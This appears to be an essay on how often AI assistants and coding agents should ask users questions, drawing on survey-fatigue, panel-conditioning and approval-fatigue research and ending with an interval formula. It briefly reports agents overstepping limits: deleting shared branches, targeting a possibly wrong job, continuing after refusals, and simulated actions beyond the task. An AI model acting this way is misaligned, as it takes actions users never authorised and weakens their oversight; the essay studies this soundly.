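Where F is large compared with people's interest in the vote, the gain can be substantial. Leininger, Rudolph and Zittlau (2016) estimate that holding a mayoral election on the same day raises turnout in European elections in Germany by about ten percentage points. Kostelka recommends combining votes for this reason. The Swiss do so routinely. Their ballot of 29 November 2026 had national questions on pension funding, fireworks, the taxation of married couples and the law on war material (Schutter, Helfenberger and Natter, 2026, *Die Resultate vom Sonntag live*).

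The drawback is that people may give each question less thought. *Bounded Rationality and Voting Decisions* (Stadelmann and Torgler, 2012) studied Swiss referendums from 1848 to 2009 and found that voters followed parliament's recommendation more often when there were several questions on the same day. This was also true of the questions that drew the fewest votes on those days, which people had probably thought about least.

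Scheduling could produce the same pattern. If the most controversial questions are scheduled on their own days, voters will disagree with parliament more often on those days, however tired they are. Stutzer and colleagues found no consistent tendency to follow the government's recommendation on crowded ballots between 1981 and 2015, and they suspect that the earlier finding comes from the first decades of the data. They accept that much longer ballots can have an effect. In California, where voters may face 30 or more choices at once, other researchers found that voters were more likely to choose the status quo on questions further down the ballot.

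Following a recommendation can be a sensible way to save effort, much like delegating the decision. But anyone using votes to learn what people want learns less from a vote cast that way.

### Who still answers an AI system

The sizes of these effects don't carry over to AI systems, because answering a prompt on a phone takes far less effort than voting. The voting equation is more useful. When an assistant asks its own user a question, the user's answer decides the matter, so P is 1 and the user has a practical reason to reply. When a developer consults millions of people about a model they all use, P is close to zero, as in a large election. Few people feel a civic duty to answer a technology company, so D is small too. Fatigue is therefore likely to be a bigger problem in public consultations than in personal ones.

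The difference between questions and occasions probably applies to both. Each interruption takes some of the user's attention however many questions it includes, so an assistant with five questions that can wait should ask them together. But if it also suggests an answer to each, the user may be accepting the suggestions without much thought by the fifth. Some questions should also be asked separately. For example, Alice's assistant shouldn't save a question about her diet to ask with four others just before dinner.

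When an AI system serves a public, a higher response rate can make a consultation less accurate. Suppose a developer consults two groups of equal size, one younger and one older, about a change to its model. The change is supported by 70% of the younger group and 40% of the older group, or 55% overall. If 30% of each group answers, the consultation measures this support correctly. But suppose 30% of the younger group and 67% of the older group answer, which were the turnout rates of the youngest and oldest Swiss voters in 2015. The overall response rate rises from 30% to 48.5%, but measured support falls to 49%, and the developer drops a change that most people wanted.

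The developer can correct for this by giving each group its proper weight, as long as the people who answer have the same views as those in their group who don't. Frequent asking makes that less likely, because the people who keep answering may be those with the strongest opinions. A skewed response also does more harm to a preference model than to a referendum. A referendum's result is still correct if the right side wins, as mostly happened in the Swiss votes, but a model of how many people want something is wrong whenever the percentages are.

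Developers could also keep an anonymous record of who responds over time, as Geneva does. If 60% of people ignore each consultation but it is a different 60% each time, most people will have had a say after a few rounds. But if the same 60% never respond, asking more often only collects more answers from the other 40%.

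## Do frequent surveys wear people out or change their answers?

Turnout figures count voters, but they don't measure how carefully people chose or whether frequent votes changed their views. Surveys can show more about both. If an assistant keeps asking Alice about her diet, she may swipe the question away or tap "yes" without reading it. Thinking about the question may also change her mind. These three responses have different causes, and a schedule that avoids one can make another worse.

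### When people stop answering

*Multiple Surveys of Students and Survey Fatigue* (Porter, Whitcomb and Weitzer, 2004) reports two randomised experiments at a liberal arts college. In one, half of the 649 final-year students received a seven-page questionnaire, and almost immediately afterwards all 649 received a different one. Of the students who received only the second questionnaire, 67% filled it in, compared with 57% of those who received both.

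The other experiment divided first-year students into four groups of 144. A survey about the dining halls got answers from 68% of the students who hadn't received a survey that year, 58% of those who had received one and 46% of those who had received two. All of these surveys went out within about six weeks. The pattern was less regular the following March, when a survey got answers from 60% of students with no earlier invitations, 63% of those with one and 47% of those with either two or three.

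Porter and colleagues suspect that some students will answer however often the college asks, which would explain why the response rate stopped falling. They also think the surveys' content matters. The group with one earlier invitation in March had received only the dining survey, which was short and about something students cared about. The groups that answered less had also received a long, intrusive survey about alcohol and drugs. Since the groups differed in which surveys they received as well as how many, the experiment can't separate survey fatigue from irritation at the alcohol and drug survey.

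### More prompts or longer ones

Psychologists have separately tested the effects of survey frequency and length in experience sampling, where a phone prompts people several times a day to report what they are doing and feeling. In *The effects of sampling frequency and questionnaire length on perceived burden, compliance*, Eisele, Vachon and colleagues randomly assigned 163 students to three, six or nine prompts a day for two weeks, with either 30 or 60 questions at each prompt.

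In *The effects of assessment intensity on participant burden, compliance, within-person variance*, Hasselhorn, Ottenstein and Lischetzke (2021) tested survey frequency and length in separate experiments. The first compared three prompts a day with nine among 313 students over one week. The second compared questionnaires of 33 and 82 questions among 282 students over two weeks.

Ulitzsch, Viechtbauer and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the effect of experience sampling study design on careless and insufficient*, reanalyzed the data from the 163 students. They estimated which answers were careless from the time students spent on each screen, rather than from what students said about their own attention.

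| | More prompts a day | More questions per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Burden people reported | Eisele and colleagues: no clear effect. Hasselhorn and colleagues: higher | Eisele and colleagues: higher. Hasselhorn and colleagues: no clear effect |
| Prompts answered | No clear effect in either study | Eisele and colleagues: fewer. Hasselhorn and colleagues: no clear effect |
| Careless answers | Eisele and colleagues, from self-reports: no clear effect. Ulitzsch and colleagues, from screen times: more | Eisele and colleagues, from self-reports: more. Ulitzsch and colleagues, from screen times: no clear effect |

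Pay may explain why studies disagree about whether frequent prompts are a burden. Eisele and colleagues offered 40, 60 or 80 euros depending on the number of prompts, but nothing extra for longer questionnaires. A student with nine short questionnaires a day faced 270 questions for 80 euros, while one with three long ones faced 180 for 40 euros. Hasselhorn and colleagues, whose participants minded the extra prompts, paid both frequency groups the same and had them swap schedules after a week to keep it fair.

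Longer questionnaires had modest effects, where they had any. Eisele and colleagues found that doubling the number of questions raised reported burden by about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. For a woman prompted three times a day, it cut the estimated chance of answering a prompt from 89% to 84%. Hasselhorn and colleagues found no drop in responses, but people given the longer questionnaire reported moods that varied less from one prompt to the next, which may mean they had stopped making fine distinctions.

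The disagreement over carelessness is harder to resolve. Ulitzsch and colleagues suggest that people skip long questionnaires but rush through frequent ones. If so, frequent surveys can make answers worse even when the response rate stays high. But their measure of carelessness had little relation to the students' own reports of attention or to their answers to trick questions that tested it, so the two studies may not have measured the same thing.

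People get quicker with practice, so speed alone doesn't prove carelessness. Stone, Schneider and colleagues (2026) show in *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures* that 706 American adults took 32% less time per prompt by the end of a week, and most of the drop came in the first nine prompts. That looks like people getting used to the questions. Practice is a weaker explanation for another study they describe, in which the share of extremely fast answers rose from 3% to 8% over 49 prompts.

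Careless answers also come in runs. *Investigating dynamics in attentive and inattentive responding together with their contextual correlates* classifies about 8% of responses as careless. Among people who found the prompts too frequent, someone who was careless at one prompt had a 91% chance of being careless at the next, compared with 63% among everyone else. If those chances stay the same from prompt to prompt, a careless run lasts an average of about 11 prompts in the first group and about three in the second. But the first group started runs less often, so they weren't necessarily careless more of the time.

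Long spells are another reason to wait before confirming a contrary answer, since a tired user may be careless both times.

Meta-analyses, which combine many studies, don't give a clear limit on how often to ask. Drexl, Ralisa and colleagues (2025), in *Readdressing the Ongoing Challenge of Missing Data in Youth Ecological Momentary Assessment*, pooled 285 samples of children and teenagers. On average, 67% of the young people invited to a study joined it, and those who joined answered 72% of their prompts. Fewer joined when there were more questions, and more dropped out of longer studies, but study design explained little of the variation in how many prompts people answered.

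*Compliance With Ecological Momentary Assessment Among Patients With Cancer* likewise finds no link across 23 studies between the number of daily prompts and the share answered. *Participant Compliance With Ecological Momentary Assessment in Movement Behavior Research Among Adolescents*, however, reports that people answered 91% of prompts in studies with one prompt a day and 77% in studies with several. Comparisons between studies are weak evidence either way, because researchers who prompt people more often tend to ask fewer questions each time.

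All of these studies probably overstate how much questioning an assistant's users would accept. People who dislike constant prompts can decline to join a study, and those who join know when it will end and are often paid. An assistant's questions have no set end. Its users do have a practical reason to answer, but only if the questions are about things they care about.

### What tired people leave out

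Fatigue can also build up within a single interview. In *Exhaustive or Exhausting?*, Jeong, Aggarwal and colleagues (2022) interviewed about 5,600 people in rural Liberia and Malawi, most of them women, for around two and a half hours each. They randomised the order of three blocks of questions, so the same question came earlier for some people than for others.

People who reached the food section an hour later in the interview reported 25% less food spending, although the order of the questions can't have changed what they had eaten. When people had to list things from memory, such as gifts of money they had made, they listed 26% to 64% fewer items on four of five topics if the questions came an hour later. When the interviewer read out a list, the same delay made people 10% to 19% less likely to report an item on four of nine topics, with no clear effect on the other five.

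People might leave things out because they have learned that saying "no" avoids follow-up questions. But Jeong and colleagues found similar effects in phone interviews of 30 to 40 minutes with people who had already done many rounds and knew which answers led to more questions. These people could have avoided follow-ups from the start, so mental tiredness is probably part of the reason. The effect can also appear without hours of questions. In a randomised experiment in Ghana, *Are we done yet?* finds that moving someone one place down the list of household members reduces the number of productive activities reported for them by 2.2%.

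Nearly all of these mistakes are omissions, so they don't cancel out over many people. Suppose an assistant ends a long set-up by asking, "Is there anything you don't want me to do without checking?" A tired user says no, and the assistant records a permission that the user might have refused ten minutes earlier. Questions like this should come first, and a developer that surveys many people should vary the order so that the same topic doesn't always come last.

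### When the question changes the person

A panel surveys the same people repeatedly. Taking part can change members' views or behaviour, or only the answers they give, so that they differ from people new to the survey. This is called *panel conditioning*. Stone and colleagues describe research in which people who repeatedly filled in an anxiety questionnaire came to apply a stricter standard for calling themselves anxious, so their scores could fall even if they felt no calmer.

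Cornesse, Blom and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental Evidence on Panel Conditioning Effects when Increasing the Surveying Frequency*, tested this in Germany early in the COVID-19 pandemic. A national panel normally surveyed its members every two months. For 16 weeks, the researchers also invited 5,598 randomly chosen members to a weekly survey about the pandemic, while 799 others stayed on the usual schedule. They then compared the two groups' answers to the regular surveys over the next year and a half.

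Of 112 comparisons, 21 showed a difference at first, but only five remained after the researchers adjusted for background characteristics and the number of comparisons. Four of the five were about the pandemic. For example, people in the weekly survey felt less personally threatened by the virus (by 0.8 points on an 11-point scale) but were more concerned about it in general.

Cornesse and colleagues conclude that conditioning is a minor issue and that most of the 21 differences arose by chance. They may underestimate conditioning, because chance alone would produce about six differences in 112 independent comparisons, and a correction as strict as theirs can remove real effects along with false ones. Every member had also received at least ten earlier rounds of the regular survey, so both groups may have changed already.

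Other studies also find small, limited effects. *Relating Question Type to Panel Conditioning* compared 981 experienced panel members with 2,809 new respondents and found differences only on questions that tested knowledge. Pew Research Center's *Measuring the Risks of Panel Conditioning in Survey Research* reports little evidence of conditioning in its American panel, but did find that joining made people slightly more likely to register to vote. Nancarrow and Cartwright's *The effect of conditioning when re-interviewing* (2006) used a typical market-research questionnaire in an experiment and found slight conditioning from frequent interviews and almost none from infrequent ones.

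Asking people about something they might do may also make them more likely to do it, which psychologists call the *question-behaviour effect*. For example, a questionnaire about whether someone intends to get a flu vaccine might remind them to book one. *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) combined 43 randomised trials with about 104,000 people and found an average effect of 0.06 standard deviations. If half of a group would have had the vaccine anyway, an effect of that size would raise the share to between 52% and 53%.

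Even that may be too high. Trials that find an effect are more likely to be published, and Miles and colleagues found signs of this publication bias. Registering a trial's plans in advance makes it harder to hide or alter a disappointing result. The six trials that were registered in advance had an average effect of −0.02, effectively zero, compared with 0.09 in the other 37.

Miles and colleagues still regard the effect as real but small and inconsistent, partly because it persisted in the trials with the lowest overall risk of bias. The registered trials seem to me the better guide, since they included more than half of all the people studied. But most of these trials compared asking people questions with not asking them, so they provide little evidence about the effect of asking the same person every week.

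### When the change is welcome

Some of these changes are good for the person. Cornesse and colleagues cite a German study in which unemployed people became more likely to join government employment programmes after taking a survey about work, which official records confirmed. If the survey reminded them of help they wanted, few of them would object. Similarly, a question on a calm morning might lead Alice to realise that she has recovered and no longer needs her rule. There is more reason to welcome such a change if the question was neutral and she would stand by her new view later.

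NORC, an American survey organisation, notes that estimates can also improve when panel members have had time to think about a topic. For example, a person who has never considered how an assistant should handle their medical information may give a more accurate answer the second time they are asked.

But a change that is good for the people in a panel can also make them less representative of everyone else. Suppose a developer asks the same 1,000 people every month how cautious its model should be with medical advice, and they start reading about the subject. Their views may become better informed, but they no longer represent the millions of users who haven't done the reading. The developer can learn from them what people think after reflection, but would be wrong to report this as current public opinion.

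An assistant with one user doesn't have this problem, because the person who answers is also the person it serves. If a question changes Alice's mind and she reports her new view, the preference model is correct. Whether the assistant should have influenced her is a separate question.

### Comparing a panel with fresh respondents

To detect conditioning, researchers can put the same questions at the same time to a new random sample from the same population, called a refreshment sample. If everyone in the original panel is still answering, any difference beyond sampling error comes from having taken part in earlier rounds. But people drop out, and those who leave may have different views from those who stay. *Handling Attrition in Longitudinal Studies* (2013) mentions an American study of school pupils in which only half the original sample remained by the final round.

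Suppose a panel begins with 1,000 people. A year later 800 remain, and 50% of them support a policy, compared with 44% of a fresh sample. The six-point gap might come from conditioning, meaning that taking part changed people's answers, or from drop-out. If taking part had changed nobody's answers, about 440 of the original 1,000 would now support the policy. Drop-out alone could then produce the gap if 400 of those supporters were among the 800 who stayed and 40 were among the 200 who left.

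Now suppose 980 people had stayed, again with 50% support. That makes 490 supporters, 50 more than the whole original panel should contain. Drop-out can't add supporters, so taking part must have changed some answers. With these levels of support, the comparison can prove conditioning only if more than 88% of the panel stays.

Okubo (2026), in *Identifying Panel Conditioning with Refreshment Samples*, proves the general result behind this example. The result holds however people decide to drop out, and following the same people for more rounds doesn't help unless researchers add an assumption about who leaves. Many researchers assume that the same kinds of people leave both groups, and compare only the people in each group who stayed for a later interview.

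### Asking each person rarely and the public often

In a rotating panel, each person answers a few times and then leaves, and a new random group joins at every round. *Handling Attrition in Longitudinal Studies* explains that the new group's first interview also serves as a refreshment sample for the older groups, as long as everyone gets the same questionnaire.

Suppose a developer wants 1,000 answers a month from a public of one million. A fixed panel would survey the same 1,000 people 12 times a year. A rotating panel could instead replace 250 of its members each month, so that each person serves for four months. Over a year, the developer would get the same 12,000 answers, but from 3,750 people, none of whom would answer more than four times. Even with monthly surveys, more than 99% of the public would not be surveyed at all that year.

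Rotation also helps when taking part does change people. Suppose it makes them more favourable to the developer's model, so that support is 2 points too high at their second interview and 3 points too high at their third and fourth. In a new fixed panel, support would appear to rise by 3 points between the first month and the third even if the public hadn't changed at all. In an established rotating panel, the error is the same every month:

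(0 + 2 + 3 + 3) / 4 = 2 points

The developer would overstate support by 2 points each month but measure changes in support correctly.

This works only while the effect of taking part and the pattern of drop-out stay the same. Okubo cites research showing that the differences between newer and older groups in official statistics grew after 1993, so errors of this kind don't always cancel. He also shows that nobody can recover the error from the combined figure alone, so a developer should publish the newcomers' answers separately. The developer should also keep people for at least three interviews, because Kiley and Vaisey's method for separating lasting changes from temporary ones needs three answers per person.

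A developer surveying the public can rotate the people it asks, because it only needs to know how many people want something, and one randomly chosen person can take another's place. But only Alice can say whether she still wants her assistant to refuse her fries. The assistant can rotate topics, asking about food one month and travel the next, though she still has to answer every question.

We also can't compare Alice with a version of herself who has never been asked the question. A developer could ask a random half of its users about their preferences every week and the rest once a year, then compare what the two groups want. This would measure how much frequent asking changes users' preferences on average, but it couldn't show whether the asking had changed Alice's.

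## What happens when an AI agent keeps asking for approval?

Alice's assistant can spread its questions over months. A coding agent, an AI system that writes software by editing files and running commands on someone's computer, may ask for permission dozens of times in an afternoon. Coding agents are therefore useful for studying how people respond to very frequent questions, and whether fewer or better questions would help.

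### Why agents ask before acting

People's instructions rarely cover everything an agent might do to carry them out. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the example of a user who asked Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to "clean up old branches" (separate versions of a project's code). The agent started deleting branches on a shared server, though the user may have meant only those on their own computer. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. Asking first could have prevented both mistakes, as long as the user read the question.

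Claude Code originally asked for approval before it ran commands or changed files. Other agents finish the whole task before the user checks anything, by which time an early mistake may have spoiled all the later work. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) compared checking only at the end with a few well-placed checks along the way. Of 48 participants, 81% preferred the intermediate checks, and tasks took 13.5% less time with them. In an earlier round of interviews, one person said that if they had to check every step, "I'd rather do it myself."

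An agent can also ask for permission repeatedly without finding out what the user wants. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions that developers had agreed to share. Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure in about 46%. These developers were early adopters, so the rates may differ for other people.

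### Approval fatigue

When an AI agent keeps asking for approval, people can stop paying attention to what they are approving, which is called *approval fatigue*. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity, an AI search company, consider it a core weakness of asking for approval of each action.

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Most of these requests are probably for safe, routine commands that a careful user would approve too, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. To measure carelessness, researchers need a request that people clearly ought to refuse.

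Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in the session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more requests.

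Each tester saw only one dangerous request, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. If the fastest clickers got through the most requests, they would make up a larger share of those who saw the command late, which could explain part of the fall. Fatigue during the session can't explain why about five in six testers approved the command early on. They may have already been in the habit of clicking "approve" at work, or may not have understood the command.

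The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own projects at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also had a stake in the results, which it published to explain why new Claude Code sessions on most of its plans would stop asking about each action. They would rely instead on an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a commentary on the announcement, software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that confirmation fatigue is real but asks for more independent verification. He was mainly questioning a separate set of security results, but someone with no stake in the answer also needs to repeat the tester study.

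An independent experiment found that people were more careful, though under easier conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the user's tasks and seven went beyond them, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. The 34 people who had to decide on every action blocked about 60% of the actions that went beyond the tasks and allowed 94% of the necessary ones.

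Yan's participants answered only 18 requests, all in plain language, and more than a third of the requests overstepped. Those requests were probably easier to spot than one dangerous command among dozens. The 60% also doesn't measure only how careful people were, since some may have approved the lounge pass because they wanted it.

Some developers notice that they pay less attention to approval requests over time. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 developers and other software practitioners. One realised that the requests were all similar and said, "after that, I stopped caring". The researchers then surveyed a larger group. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, and 34% said they had become less careful over time.

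Some people go further and turn the requests off. In Anthropic's data, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began in a mode that skips permission requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that automatic approval played a part in 80 of them. We can't estimate the risk from this without knowing how many sessions used automatic approval and caused no harm. People who stop approving each step may still be watching. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which experienced users let the agent work alone for longer but interrupted it more often.

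*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking users to approve more actions can make them less safe if their attention runs out. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, ten of them dangerous and spread evenly through the session. If it asks about all 100, and the user catches 17% of the dangerous ones in the first half and 5% in the second, the user stops about 1.1 of them on average. If it asks only about the 20 actions that look riskiest, and these include eight of the dangerous ones, a user who still catches 17% stops about 1.4. The user stops more dangerous actions with the shorter list, even though it leaves out two of them. This advantage disappears if the agent is bad at judging which actions are risky.

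### Plans and single actions

Claude Code can also show the user a plan of the whole job before starting work. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This may be because people think harder about a few large questions than about many small ones, but the rejection rates alone don't show that.

But plans also contain more to object to. Suppose users are no more careful with a plan than with a command, and object to each step 3% of the time. If their objections are independent and any one of them is enough to reject the plan, the probability that they reject a plan with *n* steps is:

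1 − 0.97ⁿ

For 16 steps, this is 39%. The whole gap could therefore arise without anyone paying more attention.

People who reject a plan are often asking the agent to change part of it and show them again. This disrupts little because the work hasn't started, while refusing a command can hold up a half-finished job. People also tend to ask for plans when a task is large or unfamiliar, which is when the agent is more likely to have misunderstood them.

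Plans also give people more information to judge by. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval prompts in current products show a bare one-line command. Even a careful reader may be unable to assess one, because the information needed to judge an action may lie elsewhere, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out. For example, emailing a spreadsheet to a colleague looks harmless to someone who doesn't know that an earlier step copied everyone's salaries into it.

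There is also direct evidence that people skim plans. *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) interviewed ten software practitioners. Six described skimming plans, limiting the time they spent on them or passing straight through, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but read the resulting code line by line. *Waypoint* also cites a different system whose engineers approved 82% of its plans, so a 39% rejection rate isn't typical of every product.

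They then had 16 developers review one plan in an ordinary coding agent and another in Waypoint, their own tool. Waypoint separates out the agent's assumptions, its main decisions and the tests the work must pass, and lets people comment on each.

| | Ordinary plan | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing and revising | 8.2 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
| Separate comments and requests | 54 | 83 |
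| Requests for tests or evidence | 6 | 20 |
| Corrections to what the software should do | 7 | 15 |
| Requests to change how the plan was presented | 12 | 7 |

The developers gave more feedback on substance with Waypoint, although they were still answering one large question about one plan. So the way a system presents a question can matter as much as the question's size. But Waypoint's plans also showed more assumptions and tests to comment on, and the developers did no better on a short quiz about the plan and the code. Similarly, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that a display spelling out an agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and feel more confident, but didn't make them meaningfully more accurate.

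Yan's experiment tested whether asking fewer questions is enough to make people more careful. One group decided on every action, another decided only on actions that an automated check flagged, and a third set rules in advance about which kinds of action needed their approval.

| When the assistant asked | Average number of requests | Overstepping actions approved when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Before every action | 18.0 | 40% |
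| When the automated check picked out the action | 10.0 | 46% |
| When the participant's own rules required it | 10.9 | 67% |

People who answered fewer requests didn't refuse more of the overstepping actions. The third group's figure partly reflects selection, because people who had ruled out a kind of action never received requests about it. But even if we include the actions their rules automatically allowed or blocked, 60% of the overstepping actions went ahead, compared with 40% when people decided on every action. Yan also recruited some of this group later than the others, so the comparison isn't fully randomized.

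A better test of large questions against small ones would show the same mistake, such as deleting the wrong folder, to some people as a single request and to others as one line of a plan. Until someone runs that test, I would read the 39% as evidence that plans give people useful things to object to, not that people read them carefully.

Approving a plan doesn't remove the need for later questions, because an agent that departs from the plan no longer has the user's approval. Felder and colleagues had agents carry out the accepted plans, then checked 51 commitments that the developers had added. The agents kept 31 of 33 from the Waypoint plans but only 11 of 18 from the ordinary ones.

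### Interruption budgets

An agent can also have a limit on how many questions it may ask, which Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) call an *interruption budget* in *Ask Less, Ask Better*. They tested it on eight language models doing customer-service tasks, such as changing an order or finding a product. Another language model played the customers and was told to reveal what they wanted only when asked.

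Zhang and colleagues also measured how much each question asks of the user. They call this the *user-attention cost*:

cost of a question = 1 + (1 − readability / 20) + (1 − value / 10)

A language model rates each of the agent's questions from 0 to 20 for how easy it is to read and from 0 to 10 for how worthwhile it is. A question is worthwhile if the task requires the answer, the user can supply it, and the agent can't find it in the conversation or look it up. Each question adds between 1 and 3 units to the session's total penalty.

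Suppose a customer wants to exchange shoes for a larger size, and the agent asks three questions. The ratings in this example are made up.

| Question | Readability | Value | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would you take navy, since black is sold out in your size? | 16 | 8 | 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4 |
| Is this about your shoe order? (The customer has no other orders.) | 18 | 1 | 1 + 0.1 + 0.9 = 2.0 |
| A long, confusing message about delivery choices | 8 | 6 | 1 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 2.0 |

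The session costs 5.4 units. If the agent drops the pointless question about the order, the cost falls to 3.4. Rewriting the delivery message to raise its readability to 16 lowers the cost further, to 3.0.

A budget of two questions would also force the agent to drop a question, but it might drop the wrong one. If it dropped the question about navy, the cost would fall to 4.0, but the customer might receive shoes in a colour they didn't want. A budget reduces the number of questions but doesn't ensure that the agent keeps the right ones or words them well.

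Two annotators compared pairs of conversations with the same number of questions to test whether the formula matches what people find tiring. When they had a preference, they judged the conversation with the higher formula score more tiring 75% of the time. The value rating alone predicted their judgments almost as well, at 74%, while the number of words in the questions did little better than chance. Pointless questions seem to tire people more than long ones do.

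Budgets saved a lot of attention, but their effect on task reward, the score for how well the agent completed the task, depends on what they are compared with.

| Budget | Cut in attention cost | Total task reward kept | Benefit of asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question | 73% | 86% | 49% |
| Two questions | 52% | 92% | 71% |
| Three questions | 36% | 94% | 80% |

The third column looks reassuring mainly because agents that asked nothing still earned most of the reward. The last column counts only the extra reward that came from asking, and agents that asked a single question kept less than half of it. Telling agents to ask sparingly reduced the loss by only 16%.

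Zhang and colleagues then had the agent check each proposed question against a record of what the user had already said. Under the same budgets, this reduced the demand on the user's attention by a further 13% with little loss of reward. The check removed 20% of the least valuable questions but only 5% of the most valuable. When the agent reviewed its questions without the record, it was no better at choosing which to drop.

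In the shopping tasks, the check sometimes failed because the agent treated options listed on a product page as things the customer had already chosen, so it didn't ask about them. Agents also asked too little about what customers wanted. Even without a budget, they uncovered only 31% of the requirements that customers were holding back.

Models differed widely in how much their questions helped. In the telecom tasks with no limit on questions, GPT-4.1 asked an average of 5.7 questions and raised its score by 5.5 points. GPT-6 Astra, a much newer model, asked an average of 1.6 and gained 31.9 points. An agent that asks good questions should therefore be allowed more of them than one that doesn't. One way to choose between questions is to estimate how much each answer would help, which is known as the value of information.

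The simulated customers didn't get tired, so the experiment couldn't show whether people answer more carefully when they have fewer questions. If they do, question budgets help more than these figures suggest. The budgets didn't count confirmations that the company's rules required, such as approval for a change to an order, so the results don't support capping requests to approve dangerous or irreversible actions.

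### Approving an action and stating a preference

Approving an action permits it only once. For example, a user might let an agent delete a folder today and still want it to ask before deleting any other folder. People may approve an action because they want it, don't care about it, trust the agent, or are in a hurry. When they state a preference, they tell the agent something about what they want that can apply to later decisions.

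What a task requires can conflict with what the user prefers. As Yan notes, a task may require booking an airport ride even though the user would prefer the assistant to ask before spending money. Approving the ride doesn't mean the user no longer wants to be asked about spending.

An agent learns very little from the approvals of tired people. Suppose 10% of its requests are for things the user doesn't want, and the user approves 97% of the requests they do want and 86% of those they don't, rates roughly based on Anthropic's figures. An approval then lowers the chance that the action was unwanted only from 10% to 9%, while a refusal raises it to about 34%. The agent should therefore learn much more from a "no" than from a "yes", and forty approvals in a row may all reflect the same habit. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, which is a problem for systems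 that predict permission decisions from past ones.

Refusals can also be ambiguous. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex stopped asking but carried on with the work, and he couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the limits he had tried to set. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting people distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. After a refusal, an agent could ask, "Should I avoid just this command, or anything that deletes files?" The answer would be a preference that could make many later requests unnecessary.

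But people may not want to settle such things in advance. When Yan let participants choose a standing rule for each of four kinds of action, they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved most of the overstepping actions they were asked about. Like the people in the kidney experiments who kept changing their answers, they may not have formed a preference yet, or may have wanted to judge each case individually.

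Suppose Alice's assistant asks late one night, "Shall I order the burger?", and she taps "yes", as she did for its last 20 requests. She may have tapped out of habit, and at most she has approved one burger. To find out whether she still wants her rule, the assistant has to ask about the rule itself, on another day, in a way she can't mistake for another approval request.

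## How can the right time to ask be calculated?

Alice's assistant should ask about her rule on another day, but it still has to choose which day. A simple model can weigh the burden of asking against the harm of following an outdated rule. The numbers used here are only illustrative.

### A formula for the interval

Suppose an assistant books travel and needs to know how much its user cares about comfort compared with price, on a scale from 0 to 10. The user's position moves up or down at random each month, whatever it did the month before. Mathematicians call this a *random walk*. The model has three quantities:

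- *s* is the variance of the drift, meaning the average squared movement in a month. With s = 0.2, a typical monthly movement is a little under half a point.
- *w* turns errors into harm. If the preference model is wrong by *e* points, the harm is w × e² a month, so doubling the error does four times the harm.
- *c* is the cost of one consultation to the user. Setting c = 1 means that all other costs are measured in consultations. With w = 0.1, being one point wrong for ten months is as bad as having to answer one question.

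Monthly movements partly cancel out, so the average squared error *t* months after an accurate answer is s × t. *Sampling for Remote Estimation of the Wiener Process over an Unreliable Channel* (2023), an engineering paper, uses the same fact. It equates the expected squared error with the age of the last reading, for a signal whose variance grows by one per unit of time.

If the assistant asks every T months, the harm starts at zero after each answer and climbs steadily to wsT just before the next question. It therefore averages wsT/2 a month. The questions cost c/T a month, so the total is:

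monthly cost = c/T + wsT/2

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second, and the total is lowest where the two are equal. Solving c/T = wsT/2 gives:

T = √(2c / ws)

With c = 1 and ws = 0.02, the best interval is 10 months. If preferences drift four times as fast, it falls to 5 months, because the interval is inversely proportional to the square root of the drift rate.

| Interval | Cost of asking per month | Harm from staleness per month | Total |
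|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.000 | 0.010 | 1.010 |
| 5 months | 0.200 | 0.050 | 0.250 |
| 10 months | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.200 |
| 20 months | 0.050 | 0.200 | 0.250 |
| 40 months | 0.025 | 0.400 | 0.425 |

A developer needs only a rough estimate of the drift. If the estimate is off by a factor of four, the developer will ask twice or half as often as it should, and the total cost will be only 25% above the minimum. Asking every month, however, costs five times the minimum.

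The economics paper *Inattentive Producers* (Reis, 2005) derives the same formula for a firm that has to pay to gather and interpret news about its costs and customers. The firm makes a plan, ignores the news for a while, and then plans again. The best time between plans is approximately √(2K/G), where K is the cost of planning and G is how fast losses build up as the plan goes out of date. In the travel example, K is c and G is ws.

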